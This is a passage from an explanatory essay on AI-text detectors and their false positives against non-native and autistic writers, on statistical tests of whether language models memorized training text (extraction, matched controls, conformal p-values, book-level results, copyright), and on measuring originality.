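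Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell to 11.6%, even though ChatGPT had now contributed to every essay. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the share flagged rose to about 57%. These experiments are good evidence that vocabulary affected the detectors of 2023, most of which used GPT-2, but weaker evidence about the effect of first language itself, because the two groups also differed in age and in the tasks they wrote for.

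Researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, got a different result with detectors built specifically for GRE essays. Schnell reports that they found no evidence of a disadvantage for non-native writers. Yang Jiang, who led the study, puts the detectors' accuracy at close to 100%.

Hao (2026) explains in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that detection is easier in this setting because the questions and time limits are fixed and the developers have many genuine essays by people who took the same test. Hao, a coauthor of the GRE study, argues that schools should regulate detectors instead of banning them. The GRE result shows that a detector can avoid this bias when its developers train and test it on the right population, but not that a general detector will avoid it on homework.

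Newer studies also disagree:

- Al Ali and colleagues tested Plagramme on the same English essays. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays, or 23.1%, and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no correlation with how predictable the essays were, so low perplexity does not seem to explain the remaining gap.
- The same researchers found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech. Under their scoring model, non-native Czech essays had 9% higher average surprisal than those of native schoolchildren, whereas the TOEFL essays had 16% lower surprisal than the American ones. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, but grammatical errors make it less so, and Czech has more word endings to get wrong.
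- Stowe and colleagues found in 2026 that sixteen systems labeled English learners' essays as machine-written more often, according to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026).
- Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported in 2023 that its own product showed no statistically significant bias against English learners in texts of at least 300 words.

*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, gives median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments. It infers that non-native students are about 17 times as likely to be falsely accused. That ratio does not apply to detectors in general, because their error rates differ so much.

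In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, using documents from 2018 to 2022 to measure false positives. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of these documents, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%, and a detector that uses the probability ranks of tokens flagged 100.0%. At its standard threshold, that last detector provides no evidence about who wrote manuscripts like these.

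Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a professionally edited version, so the author and subject stayed the same. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate rose to 31.6%, while the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different sizes for these changes but the same directions. Better English can therefore make a false flag more or less likely, depending on the detector. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.

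### Autistic writers

Some autistic people report that others mistake their writing for a machine's. One professor, falsely accused in 2023 of using AI to write emails, thought being autistic might have been the reason. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether a detector makes this mistake too. They collected 59,947 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums with similar personal stories, then ran them through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to identify GPT-2 output.

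The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by "likely-autistic" writers and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for features such as length and perplexity, Chambers and Kelley found that the odds of a flag were 1.25 times as high for the first group. Because that group's posts were shorter on average and the detector flagged short posts more often, the researchers repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. In this test, it flagged 1.7% of the first group's posts and 1.2% of the others, and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.50.

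The difference is statistically significant but small, at four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Chambers and Kelley could not confirm who was autistic, so both groups may have mixed autistic and non-autistic writers, which could have hidden part of a larger difference. Some of the newer posts may also have been machine-written. Low perplexity does not explain the result, because the likely-autistic posts were about as predictable as the others or slightly less so. Results from a single 2019 detector are also weak evidence about current products.

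In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers said so. These are the teenagers' own reports, and they do not show how often a detector was involved, since false accusations can also begin without one.

### Other reasons for low perplexity

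A perplexity-based detector can mistake the US Constitution, written in 1787, for machine output. Copies of it appear all over the internet, so a scoring model probably memorized much of it during training and assigns high probabilities to its words.

Comparing surprisal with entropy does not solve this problem. Llama's surprisal on the memorized *Alice in Wonderland* excerpt was lower than its entropy, a pattern that Fast-DetectGPT treats as a sign of machine authorship.

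Quoting a long passage from a well-known human text can affect the score of an honest essay. Suppose a student writes 120 tokens at 4 bits each and quotes 80 tokens from the Constitution at 0.1 bits each. The average falls from 4 bits per token to 2.44, and the perplexity falls from 16 to about 5.4. Removing the quotation and scoring the rest would correct this.

Formulaic writing can also be predictable without being memorized. Al Ali and colleagues found that average surprisal was 29% lower in Czech thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 than in human writing from a general collection of news, fiction and nonfiction. It was 35% lower in machine text imitating that collection, so the machine text was only slightly more predictable than the human abstracts.

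Text can have low surprisal both because the scoring model was trained on similar text and because its style is predictable. Human-written Wikipedia articles had 27% lower surprisal than the general collection, which Al Ali and colleagues attribute to such text being in the scoring model's training data. But new Wikipedia-style articles by GPT-4o also had 22% lower surprisal than its other output. The scoring model could not have memorized those articles, so the predictable style of an encyclopedia probably explains much of the effect.

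An investigator can check whether flagged text is formulaic by scoring other human texts of the same kind to see how predictable the genre is. A search for the exact words can reveal a famous source that the detector's model may have memorized. If it did memorize the passage, a model that never trained on it should assign it a lower probability. If the text seems neither formulaic nor memorized, machine authorship becomes more plausible, though the writer may have a plain style.

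### What the student did, and how to find out

Even a correct flag doesn't show how the student used AI. Schnell distinguishes between a writer who asks a chatbot to correct grammar, one who accepts its outline but writes every sentence, and one who rebuilds a machine-generated draft paragraph by paragraph. A rule against AI might forbid all three or only the last. Neither "human" nor "AI" alone describes how Schnell's own paper was written, because GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures and wrote parts of the early drafts, and Schnell then rewrote most sections and corrected errors.

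Drafts, notes and revision histories record how a text developed. Hao adds keystroke logs, which show the pauses, bursts of typing and corrections of composing. These patterns are mostly missing or very different when someone pastes or copies out a finished essay. Suppose a student who wrote the essay is 20 times as likely to have a detailed revision history as one whose essay came from a chatbot. In Schnell's class with a 1% base rate, such a history would lower the probability that a flagged essay is machine-written from 16% to just under 1%. A missing history is much weaker evidence, because many honest writers keep no drafts.

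On a test with a few fixed questions, an investigator can also generate many machine answers to each question and look for passages they share with the student's answer. Hao describes a detector called GPTCollider that does this, and suggests generating about 200 essays per question. Matching passages give the student something specific to respond to, unlike a score alone. The method is impractical for assignments with open-ended topics.

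A teacher can also question the student. Schnell suggests asking why the essay uses a particular example, where a quotation came from or how the argument would change under a new assumption. The teacher can choose each question based on the last answer, whereas a detector has only the finished text. Suppose a student who used a chatbot is ten times as likely to fail this interview as one who did not. In the same example, a failure would then raise the probability that the student used a chatbot from 16% to about 66%.

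This calculation assumes that the flag and the interview err for unrelated reasons. A student working in a second language may write prose that triggers the detector and also struggle to answer quickly in person, so the two results together can be much weaker evidence than they seem. A student who has studied a chatbot's essay carefully may also explain it well. For many assignments, the teacher needs to know what the student understands, and the interview is better evidence of that than of who wrote the sentences.

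## When verbatim output shows that a model memorized its training data

Perplexity-based detectors misclassify the US Constitution because language models memorize it. In copyright lawsuits, the parties dispute whether models memorize their training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposing positions. Book authors say that a model is a giant copy machine that stores their works, and technology companies say that it contains only "statistical correlations".

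The usual evidence of memorization is an output that repeats a long passage word for word:

1. The model produced a long, exact copy of a passage from its training data.
2. This would be extremely improbable if the model had not memorized the passage.
3. The model therefore memorized it.

The lottery objection fails here, as it did for page 40 of the novel. The weak point is the second premise, which requires knowing how probable the passage would be under a model that had learned only the general patterns of language. The probability for page 40 came from an assumed 3 bits per token, but researchers have to measure it for real passages.

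### From GPT-2 to the 50-token test

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the first study of extraction from a large language model, GPT-2. They counted a string as extractable if some opening text makes it the model's most probable continuation, a definition quoted in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). They noted that any string would meet this definition for many models, because a prompt can contain the string after the instruction "Repeat the following sentence", which those models follow. They avoided such cases by using only short prompts.

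Even then, Carlini and colleagues found many false positives in predictable text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated. They therefore compared GPT-2's score with a second measure of predictability, from either a smaller model or a file-compression program, and kept only the outputs to which GPT-2 gave an "unexpectedly high" probability by comparison.

Later researchers adopted a simpler test called discoverable extraction. They take 100 tokens from the training data, prompt the model with the first 50, and check whether greedy decoding produces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words of English.

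Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, and it can miss passages that a model has memorized well. Suppose the model gives 49 of the 50 tokens in the second half a probability of 99% each, but at the remaining position gives the correct token 45% and another token 50%. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token there, so the passage fails the test, yet full sampling would produce it 27% of the time. Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed using this probability as the score, a method called probabilistic extraction. It requires no sampling, because one run of the model over the 100 tokens gives the probability of every token in the second half, and multiplying those probabilities gives the score.

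### Two hundred books

In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues applied probabilistic extraction to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file sharing and was used by several developers for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window along each book, ten characters at a time. For *The Great Gatsby*, which has 270,870 characters, this produced about 27,000 overlapping tests.

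The second half of a window counted as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1% under top-k sampling with k = 40. That requires an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 tokens. One passage from *The Great Gatsby* had a probability of 35% under Llama 1 30B, so prompting the model with the first half should produce the rest about once in every three attempts.

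By this measure, most of the models memorized little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B memorized some famous books almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel's first chapter, it reproduced the whole book nearly word for word, without any random sampling. General predictability can't plausibly explain a match that long.

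A 50-token passage with a probability of 0.1% has a surprisal of about 10 bits, whereas 50 tokens of ordinary prose, at 3 bits per token, have 150. The difficult cases lie between the two. The 2025 study set its threshold high to avoid false positives, and suggested that matches with probabilities close to zero might be attributed to "a monkey at the typewriter". It did not settle how far below 0.1% a probability could be and still be evidence of memorization.

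### Completing text that researchers removed

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, raised an objection to the whole approach. They tested the second premise directly by removing passages from the training data and training the model again:

1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
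2. They prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it completed the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 sequences.
3. They deleted those 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a second model from scratch on what was left, and repeated the test on the deleted sequences.

They ran the experiment with four filters. The weakest removed only exact copies, and the others removed any stretch of text that shared a shorter run of tokens with a deleted sequence. The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model were:

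| What the filter removed | Training data kept | Deleted sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 50-token copies | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Text sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Text sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Text sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.1% | 1.1% |

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the weakest version with a larger training run. They retrained a small OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens after removing every exact copy of 1,000 sequences that an earlier version of the model had memorized. The new model still completed 74.4% of these sequences according to the main text, or "above 60%" according to the appendix.

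In both studies, the researchers tested only sequences that a similar model had already completed, which favors stock text. Many of the sequences in the replication were software licenses, and others came from a genealogy website that prints the same paragraph for every surname. These percentages therefore don't measure the chance that a model will complete an arbitrary passage it has never seen.

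The objection is serious for sequences of this kind, though. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the researchers chose only sequences that the first model completed, and the second model completed 40% of them. A completion is therefore at most about 2.5 times as probable if the training data contained an exact copy as if it did not. With the strictest filter, the ratio rises to about 90.

The sequences that survived explain much of the result. After the removal of exact copies, they included the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, a template for citing online study guides, and a page of questions about the origins of an Irish family name. Liu and colleagues took two surviving sequences from each of the three weaker filters, searched the training data for similar text, and found near copies of all six. One copy of the Sixth Amendment left out a few words, and another was capitalized differently.

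With the strictest filter, most of what remained was patterns that a reader could also continue, such as the ten times table, an alphabetical index or a list of numbered problems. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a passage.

They also showed that someone could exploit the gap. They fine-tuned models on many damaged copies of a recent text, in which random tokens replaced some of the originals. Some of the models then reproduced the undamaged text, although no copy contained a long run of it and a search of the training data for exact matches would have found nothing.

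Cooper and colleagues (2026) reply that a near copy should count as part of the training data. A model trained on the Sixth Amendment with different capitalization would therefore show memorization by completing the amendment. They count a passage as part of the training data if the data contain any sequence within a chosen distance of it, such as five changed tokens.

This explains most of the 40% result. The reply's claim that Liu and colleagues did not remove near copies from the text they treated as unseen is less fair. The stricter filters removed many near copies, and the completion rate fell to 1.1%. Both groups accept that an exact match can come from near copies or from a simple pattern, such as a times table. Only near copies involve memorization, so a test of memorization needs to estimate how much of a text a model could reproduce just because the text is predictable.

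### Why a match needs a comparison

A model can reproduce training text verbatim without having memorized it if the prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data, and it copied 70.1% of them exactly. It also copied 70.6% of 3,000 entries written after its training ended. The model was following the instruction in both cases, so the exact matches are not evidence of memorization.

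The same mistake can take less obvious forms. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed that a model has memorized a text if a program can find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model produce it. Their examples included the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". Using a slightly relaxed criterion, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce this 17-token line. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training. That prompt contained several of the remark's words. Llama may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but success on this test is not enough to show it.

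Their remedy is a matched comparison, running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. The scores of the unseen text show how high a probability can go without memorization. Anything that raises the probability of both kinds of text, such as an instruction, a leaked phrase or a repetitive style, also raises the probability needed to indicate memorization.

Liu and colleagues compared two models on the same text, whereas the matched comparison uses one model on two sets of text. This takes far less compute because it doesn't require retraining a model, but it depends on finding unseen text that is equally predictable.

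### The conformal test

When researchers can sample many passages from a source, Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a conformal test, a standard statistical method that uses only the rank of each score. The passage under suspicion is the candidate, and the unseen passages are the controls. With N controls, the conformal p-value is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

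Suppose there are 19 controls, and the three most probable have generation probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹. A candidate with a probability of 10⁻⁵ is more probable than all the controls, so its p-value is 1/20, or 5%. A candidate at 10⁻⁸ is less probable than one control, so its p-value is 2/20, or 10%. A candidate at 10⁻¹⁰ is less probable than two, so its p-value is 3/20, or 15%.

An investigator who accepts a false-positive rate of 10% claims memorization for the first two candidates but not the third. This is the same as requiring a candidate's probability to exceed that of the second-highest control, 10⁻⁹. With 19 controls, the p-value cannot be below 1/20, however probable the candidate is. To reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the investigator needs at least 999 controls.

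The calculation assumes only exchangeability, not any theory of how predictable English is. Exchangeability here means that if the model had never seen the candidate, the candidate's score would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It would then have a 1 in 20 chance of coming first and a 1 in 10 chance of being in the top two.

A researcher who plants a canary guarantees that it is comparable to the controls by drawing the string at random. With text that already exists, the researcher can only choose controls that match the candidates as closely as possible in source, format, length and subject. If the candidates were legal notices and the controls were short stories, every notice could score higher than every story even if the model had memorized none of the notices.

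Controls that are less predictable than the candidates set the threshold too low and produce false claims of memorization. Undetected training text in the controls usually sets the threshold too high, which hides real memorization. This second mistake is common because new documents often quote old ones.

Sometimes no closely matched control text exists. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a test of whether a model memorized the existing ones has to use other mysteries or general prose as controls. Cooper and colleagues advise qualifying any claim of memorization accordingly.

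The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate for a particular set will usually lie between 0.03% and 0.2%. The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time, so testing 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1% would produce about five false claims of memorization. A researcher with 5,000 controls could test no more than 250 candidates if they used a Bonferroni correction to keep the chance of any false claim below 5%.

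Failing the test is not evidence that the model did not memorize the passage. Under top-k sampling, for instance, a well-known passage scores zero if even one of its tokens falls outside the top k. A different prompt might also make the model produce the passage. The test limits false claims of memorization, but it can miss any amount of actual memorization.

### Ten tokens and fifty tokens of Wikipedia

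Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose developers have published its training data. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all of which were in the training data. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or 50 exactly:

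| Length of the match | Training passages completed | False-positive floor from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the controls support for this test. At 10 tokens, it is about 24% of the rate for training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction would be expected even from unseen text. The comparison cannot identify which matches belong to that quarter. Researchers who tested only training passages would have attributed all 7.54% to memorization.

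At 50 tokens, the floor is 0.04%. The formula counts the one control that the model completed and always adds one more. The completed control turned out to contain older text that the model had probably seen, so even 0.04% is an overestimate. For a single next token, the model was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls, so a correct prediction is hardly any evidence of memorization.

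Greedy decoding understates the advantage of long matches. Cooper and colleagues used generation probabilities instead. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 95% to count as memorized, while a 50-token continuation needed only about 9 in a million. The threshold for short continuations is high because many of them, such as the rest of a place name or a standard phrase, are nearly certain for any good model.

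With the false-positive rate subtracted, 1.06% of the training passages passed the 10-token test and 2.64% passed the 50-token test. The longer test detected more memorization even though the model completed far fewer of the passages outright.

Before the subtraction, 2.74% of training passages passed the 50-token test, compared with an expected 0.1% of unseen ones, so the likelihood ratio was about 27. If the chance that a developer had trained on an article was 50% before the test, a pass would raise it to 96%. If the chance was 1%, a pass would raise it only to about 21%. As with a detector's flags, a p-value below 0.1% does not mean that the chance of wrongly concluding the article was in the training data is below 0.1%.

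A few bad controls can also change the result. A long manual check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing those 12 raised the estimated rate of memorization from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest level the controls allow, where a candidate must beat all of them.

### Four books and their successors

A copyright case is usually about one book, which is not a random sample. Overlapping windows from the same book are not exchangeable either, because neighboring windows share most of their words. Cooper and colleagues therefore use a census for single books. They score every window in the book and every window in a later book by the same author, which the model cannot have seen, and compare the two sets of scores.

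They did this for four books from Books3 with Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data end in December 2023. For each pair, the threshold is the highest probability of any window in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten. The last column gives the share of the earlier book that lies within a 50-token stretch above the threshold:

| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Share above it |
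|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

Only one window of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, passed. The model trained on this book as well as the other three, so training on a book is not enough for a model to memorize it.

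Before setting the thresholds, the researchers removed quotations from the later books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama has surely memorized. Leaving such lines in could have pushed the threshold close to one. A person checked that each removed passage came from an older source.

The census has no false-positive rate. Its threshold is the highest score in one control book, and a different control book would have given a different threshold. The thresholds for the four pairs differ by a factor of up to a million, so the choice of control book could matter a lot. Cooper and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of each book scores at least 100,000 times its threshold. The shares fell only to 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, so the main result does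 not depend on the exact cutoff.

The books are also imperfectly matched because, by 2023, the internet was full of summaries, reviews and discussions of *The Da Vinci Code*. A model trained on them could predict parts of the novel better than a sequel nobody had discussed yet, which would raise the novel's scores even if the model hadn't memorized any of its sentences. This seems unlikely to explain the scores for most of the book, but it could explain some windows just above the threshold.

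### How 10⁻²⁰ can be evidence

A model may have memorized a 50-token passage even if it gives the passage a probability of only 10⁻²⁰. At that length, the model gave each correct token a probability of about 40% on average, or 1.3 bits of surprisal per token. Ordinary prose of the same length, at 3 bits per token, would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the passage is about 10²⁵ times more probable.

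Comparing a window with average prose overstates the evidence for memorization, since some windows of any novel are easy to predict. The census therefore uses the most predictable window in the whole control book as its threshold. In *The Secret of Secrets*, no window of Dan Brown's own prose scored above 10⁻²¹. A window of *The Da Vinci Code* at 10⁻²⁰ is ten times more probable than that threshold, so it barely counts as memorized. A window of *The Hunger Games* with the same probability is ten million times above the threshold for that book, which is much stronger evidence.

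How strongly a generation probability suggests memorization depends on the passage and the experiment. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ would not have been evidence of memorization in the Wikipedia experiment, where the threshold was about 9 in a million. The threshold was that high because encyclopedia entries contain many formulaic stretches that a model can predict without having seen them. The experiments also used different models and different rules for setting the threshold.

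A memorized passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would still never turn up in practice. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p independent attempts. For p = 10⁻²⁰, that is 3 × 10²⁰ attempts, or about 9.5 billion years at a thousand attempts per second. At the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

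Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for passages whose score clears a threshold from a matched comparison and which the model is almost certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts, such as 100,000. By this definition, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable, compared with the 68.5% that shows evidence of memorization. If a copy may differ from the original by up to five tokens, at least 18.7% is extractable.

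Besides random sampling, Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search that returns 800 continuations with about as much computation as 20 samples. It recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, including 1.8% that sampling would not have reached within 100,000 attempts. All of these figures apply to a user who already has the book and enters the 50 tokens that precede each passage.

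### The monkey at the typewriter

People sometimes dismiss verbatim output as evidence of memorization. They argue that a model sampling at random will eventually reproduce any book, just as a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random will eventually type all of Shakespeare, so a match shows only that someone tried often enough.

Cooper and colleagues think this argument should be dropped. A language model is not equally likely to choose every token, so the right baseline is a model that writes fluent prose but has not memorized this passage. The number of attempts the passage would take should be judged against that baseline.

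The argument is right that a person who samples a model a million times and reports the single match has to correct for the other attempts, as does the user who posts the best of fifty poems. But the correction would raise a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻³⁹ at most, which makes no practical difference for a long passage of ordinary prose, though it could change the conclusion for a ten-token phrase.

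Probabilistic extraction avoids even this problem, because the researcher calculates the probability that the model would output the passage instead of waiting for a match. Whether that probability is 35% or 10⁻²⁰, repeating the calculation gives practically the same answer. Luck could still affect which controls the researcher picked.

The 2025 book study therefore had too little reason to suggest that matches with tiny probabilities might have been produced by chance. Its 0.1% cutoff is still a reasonable way to find passages that a user might see, but as a test of memorization it misses most of the memorized text that the matched comparison finds in *The Da Vinci Code*.

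### Membership, memorization, extraction and legal copying

Four different claims are easy to confuse in a dispute over a model's output. Each can be true of a passage when the next one is false:

| Claim | What has to be true | A case where it goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The training data contained the passage or a near copy | Almost all of *Killer Instinct*, which Llama trained on without detectable memorization |
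| Memorization | The model gives the passage a probability too high for predictability to explain | A window of *The Da Vinci Code* at 10⁻²⁰, which nobody could obtain by sampling |
| Extraction | Prompting reproduces the memorized passage within a realistic number of attempts | The Sixth Amendment, which nobody owns |
| Legal copying | The law treats a file, a model or an output as a copy of a protected work | A copy that the law permits, for instance as fair use |

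The four claims are not strictly ordered, because copying in the legal sense can occur without the other three. A company that downloads a pirated novel has made a copy, even if it never trains a model on the file. If a user pastes a passage into the prompt and the model repeats it verbatim, the output does not show that the passage was in the training data or that the model memorized it, but the output may still be a copy in law.

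Cooper and colleagues explain in the 2025 book study that a model and its outputs raise separate questions under US law. A model that has memorized all or a substantial part of a protected book may itself be or contain an infringing copy, which could matter even if nobody can practically extract the text. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, as they have with pirated DVDs, so in principle they could order the destruction of a model.

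The copy might also qualify as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Two US decisions had held by then that training a language model can be fair use, with significant limits. According to the study, the analysis will probably differ for a memorized copy inside a model, especially an open-weight model that the developer gives to other people, and a verbatim output is less likely to qualify as fair use than the model is.

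The measurements do not clearly favor either side. Llama's near-perfect copy of a Harry Potter novel is hard to reconcile with the claim that models contain only abstract correlations. But most of the models memorized little of most books, so an author cannot use the memorization of someone else's book as evidence that a model memorized theirs. These differences between books and between models also make it harder for authors to sue as a class.

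A statistical threshold also doesn't settle how much text counts for legal purposes. The matched comparison tests whether predictability can explain a passage's probability, but a court might care more about whether a user would ever see the words. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, the matched comparison counts 68.5% of the book, while a test of whether a user would see the words, allowing 100,000 attempts per passage, counts 12.3%.

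## Whether unusual wording shows originality

If a long match with an existing book is evidence of copying, it is tempting to treat the absence of a match as evidence of originality. In full, the argument is:

1. The text is improbable relative to earlier writing.
2. A text that is improbable relative to earlier writing is new.
3. The text is apt, meaning that it makes sense and suits its purpose.
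4. A text that is both new and apt is creative.
5. The text is therefore creative.

Most automatic measures of originality test only how improbable the wording is. Someone who relies on them still has to show that the unusual words express something new and that the text is good.

### Definitions of creativity

The psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out the standard definition of creativity in 2012, which requires originality and effectiveness. Others call effectiveness value, usefulness or appropriateness. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden adds surprise, defining creativity as the ability to have ideas that are "new, surprising and valuable".

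Boden also distinguishes psychological creativity, which produces ideas new to the person who has them, from historical creativity, which produces ideas nobody has had before. A student who reinvents a known proof is creative only in the psychological sense. *Creative Priming* (2026) studies psychological creativity in language models, partly on the grounds that the gap between the two shrinks as models absorb more of what people have written. The gap doesn't close completely, since a model can train on a book without retaining a detectable trace of it.

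The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton combined originality, usefulness and surprise in a formula:

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

An idea's score is (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), where p is the initial probability that the person would come up with the idea, u is how useful the idea turns out to be, and v is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. All three lie between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − p measures originality, and 1 − v measures surprise. An idea with p = 0.01, u = 0.8 and v = 0.1 scores 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.71. A useless idea scores zero, however improbable it was.

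Extreme improbability barely raises the score in this formula. Lowering p from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁸¹ raises it only from 0.71 to 0.72. The formula also defines p as the probability of an idea, not of one particular wording. If a chatbot suggests using a brick as a doorstop in half of its answers, p is 0.5, even if each exact answer has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. To estimate p, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that express the idea, or sample many answers and count how often the idea appears.

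### The generating model and its temperature

A model's own probabilities cannot identify which of its paragraphs are original, because its fresh and stale paragraphs are about equally improbable. Raising the temperature makes the output more surprising without adding new ideas. In the earlier example of four words that could follow "I wrote a", a temperature of 2 raises the probability of "waffle" from 5% to 12%. The expected surprisal, measured under the original distribution, rises from 1.65 to 1.98 bits. If every choice in a 200-token text were like this one, the text's surprisal would rise by about 65 bits, making it roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ times less probable.

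Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, measured how raising the temperature affects quality in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They based their novelty score on four-word sequences that do not occur in the Pile, a large collection of text for training models. Doubling the temperature raised average novelty by 36.5%, from 0.447 to 0.610, but cut average quality by 56.1%, from 0.506 to 0.222. Wang and colleagues define creativity as novelty times quality. Multiplying the averages suggests that creativity fell from roughly 0.226 to 0.135.

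They also tested other methods people use to make models more creative, such as giving the model a persona. Of the ten settings tested, including two higher temperatures, eight raised novelty but lowered quality, and one lowered both. Min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less probable than the most likely one, was the only method that improved quality, but it reduced novelty.

### What counts as earlier writing

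Wang and colleagues treat the reference distribution as something the evaluator has to choose and state. The main candidates are the model's training data, the web and what readers expect.

Searching the training data shows whether the model could have copied the wording, but this is possible only when the developer has published the data. The search also misses any text the model never saw, so an old joke absent from the training data would look new. The choice of corpus can change the score considerably. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, searched two training collections for the five-word sequences in a set of reference solutions to practical problems. About 60% of the sequences were missing from Dolma, the collection behind the OLMo models, and 75% from the Pile.

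The web covers more writing, but not all of it. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) measures originality against a collection of 900 million web documents. If a newer model learned a phrase from a later page or a private archive, the phrase would be missing from this collection and would wrongly count as new. Without a correction, famous works would wrongly count as unoriginal. Hemingway's sentences, for example, are all over the web and would score zero, so Lu, Sclar and colleagues remove any document that copies, quotes or cites a work before they score it.

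The choice of reference corpus may also explain why studies disagree about whether alignment tuning makes models more original. Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered models' originality by an average of 30.1% when measured against web text. Padmakumar and colleagues found that tuning raised originality when measured against the training data. They suggest that the choice of corpus accounts for the difference, but they compared only one model before and after tuning, so it could also be specific to that model.

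Judging surprise by readers' expectations comes closest to what people mean by the word, but readers know only a little of what others have written. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that a novice might give a high score to a poem that the model copied word for word from its training data. Readers also differ in what they have read, so a phrase that an editor has seen a hundred times may be new to a child.

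### How the scores work

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and n-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the reference corpus. Suppose the text is "The moon hung over the harbor like a forgotten invoice", and the corpus contains "The moon hung over the harbor" but none of the sentence's four-word sequences that include a later word. The sentence has seven four-word sequences. Three lie within the first six words, so the other four are unseen and the 4-gram novelty is 4/7, or 57%.

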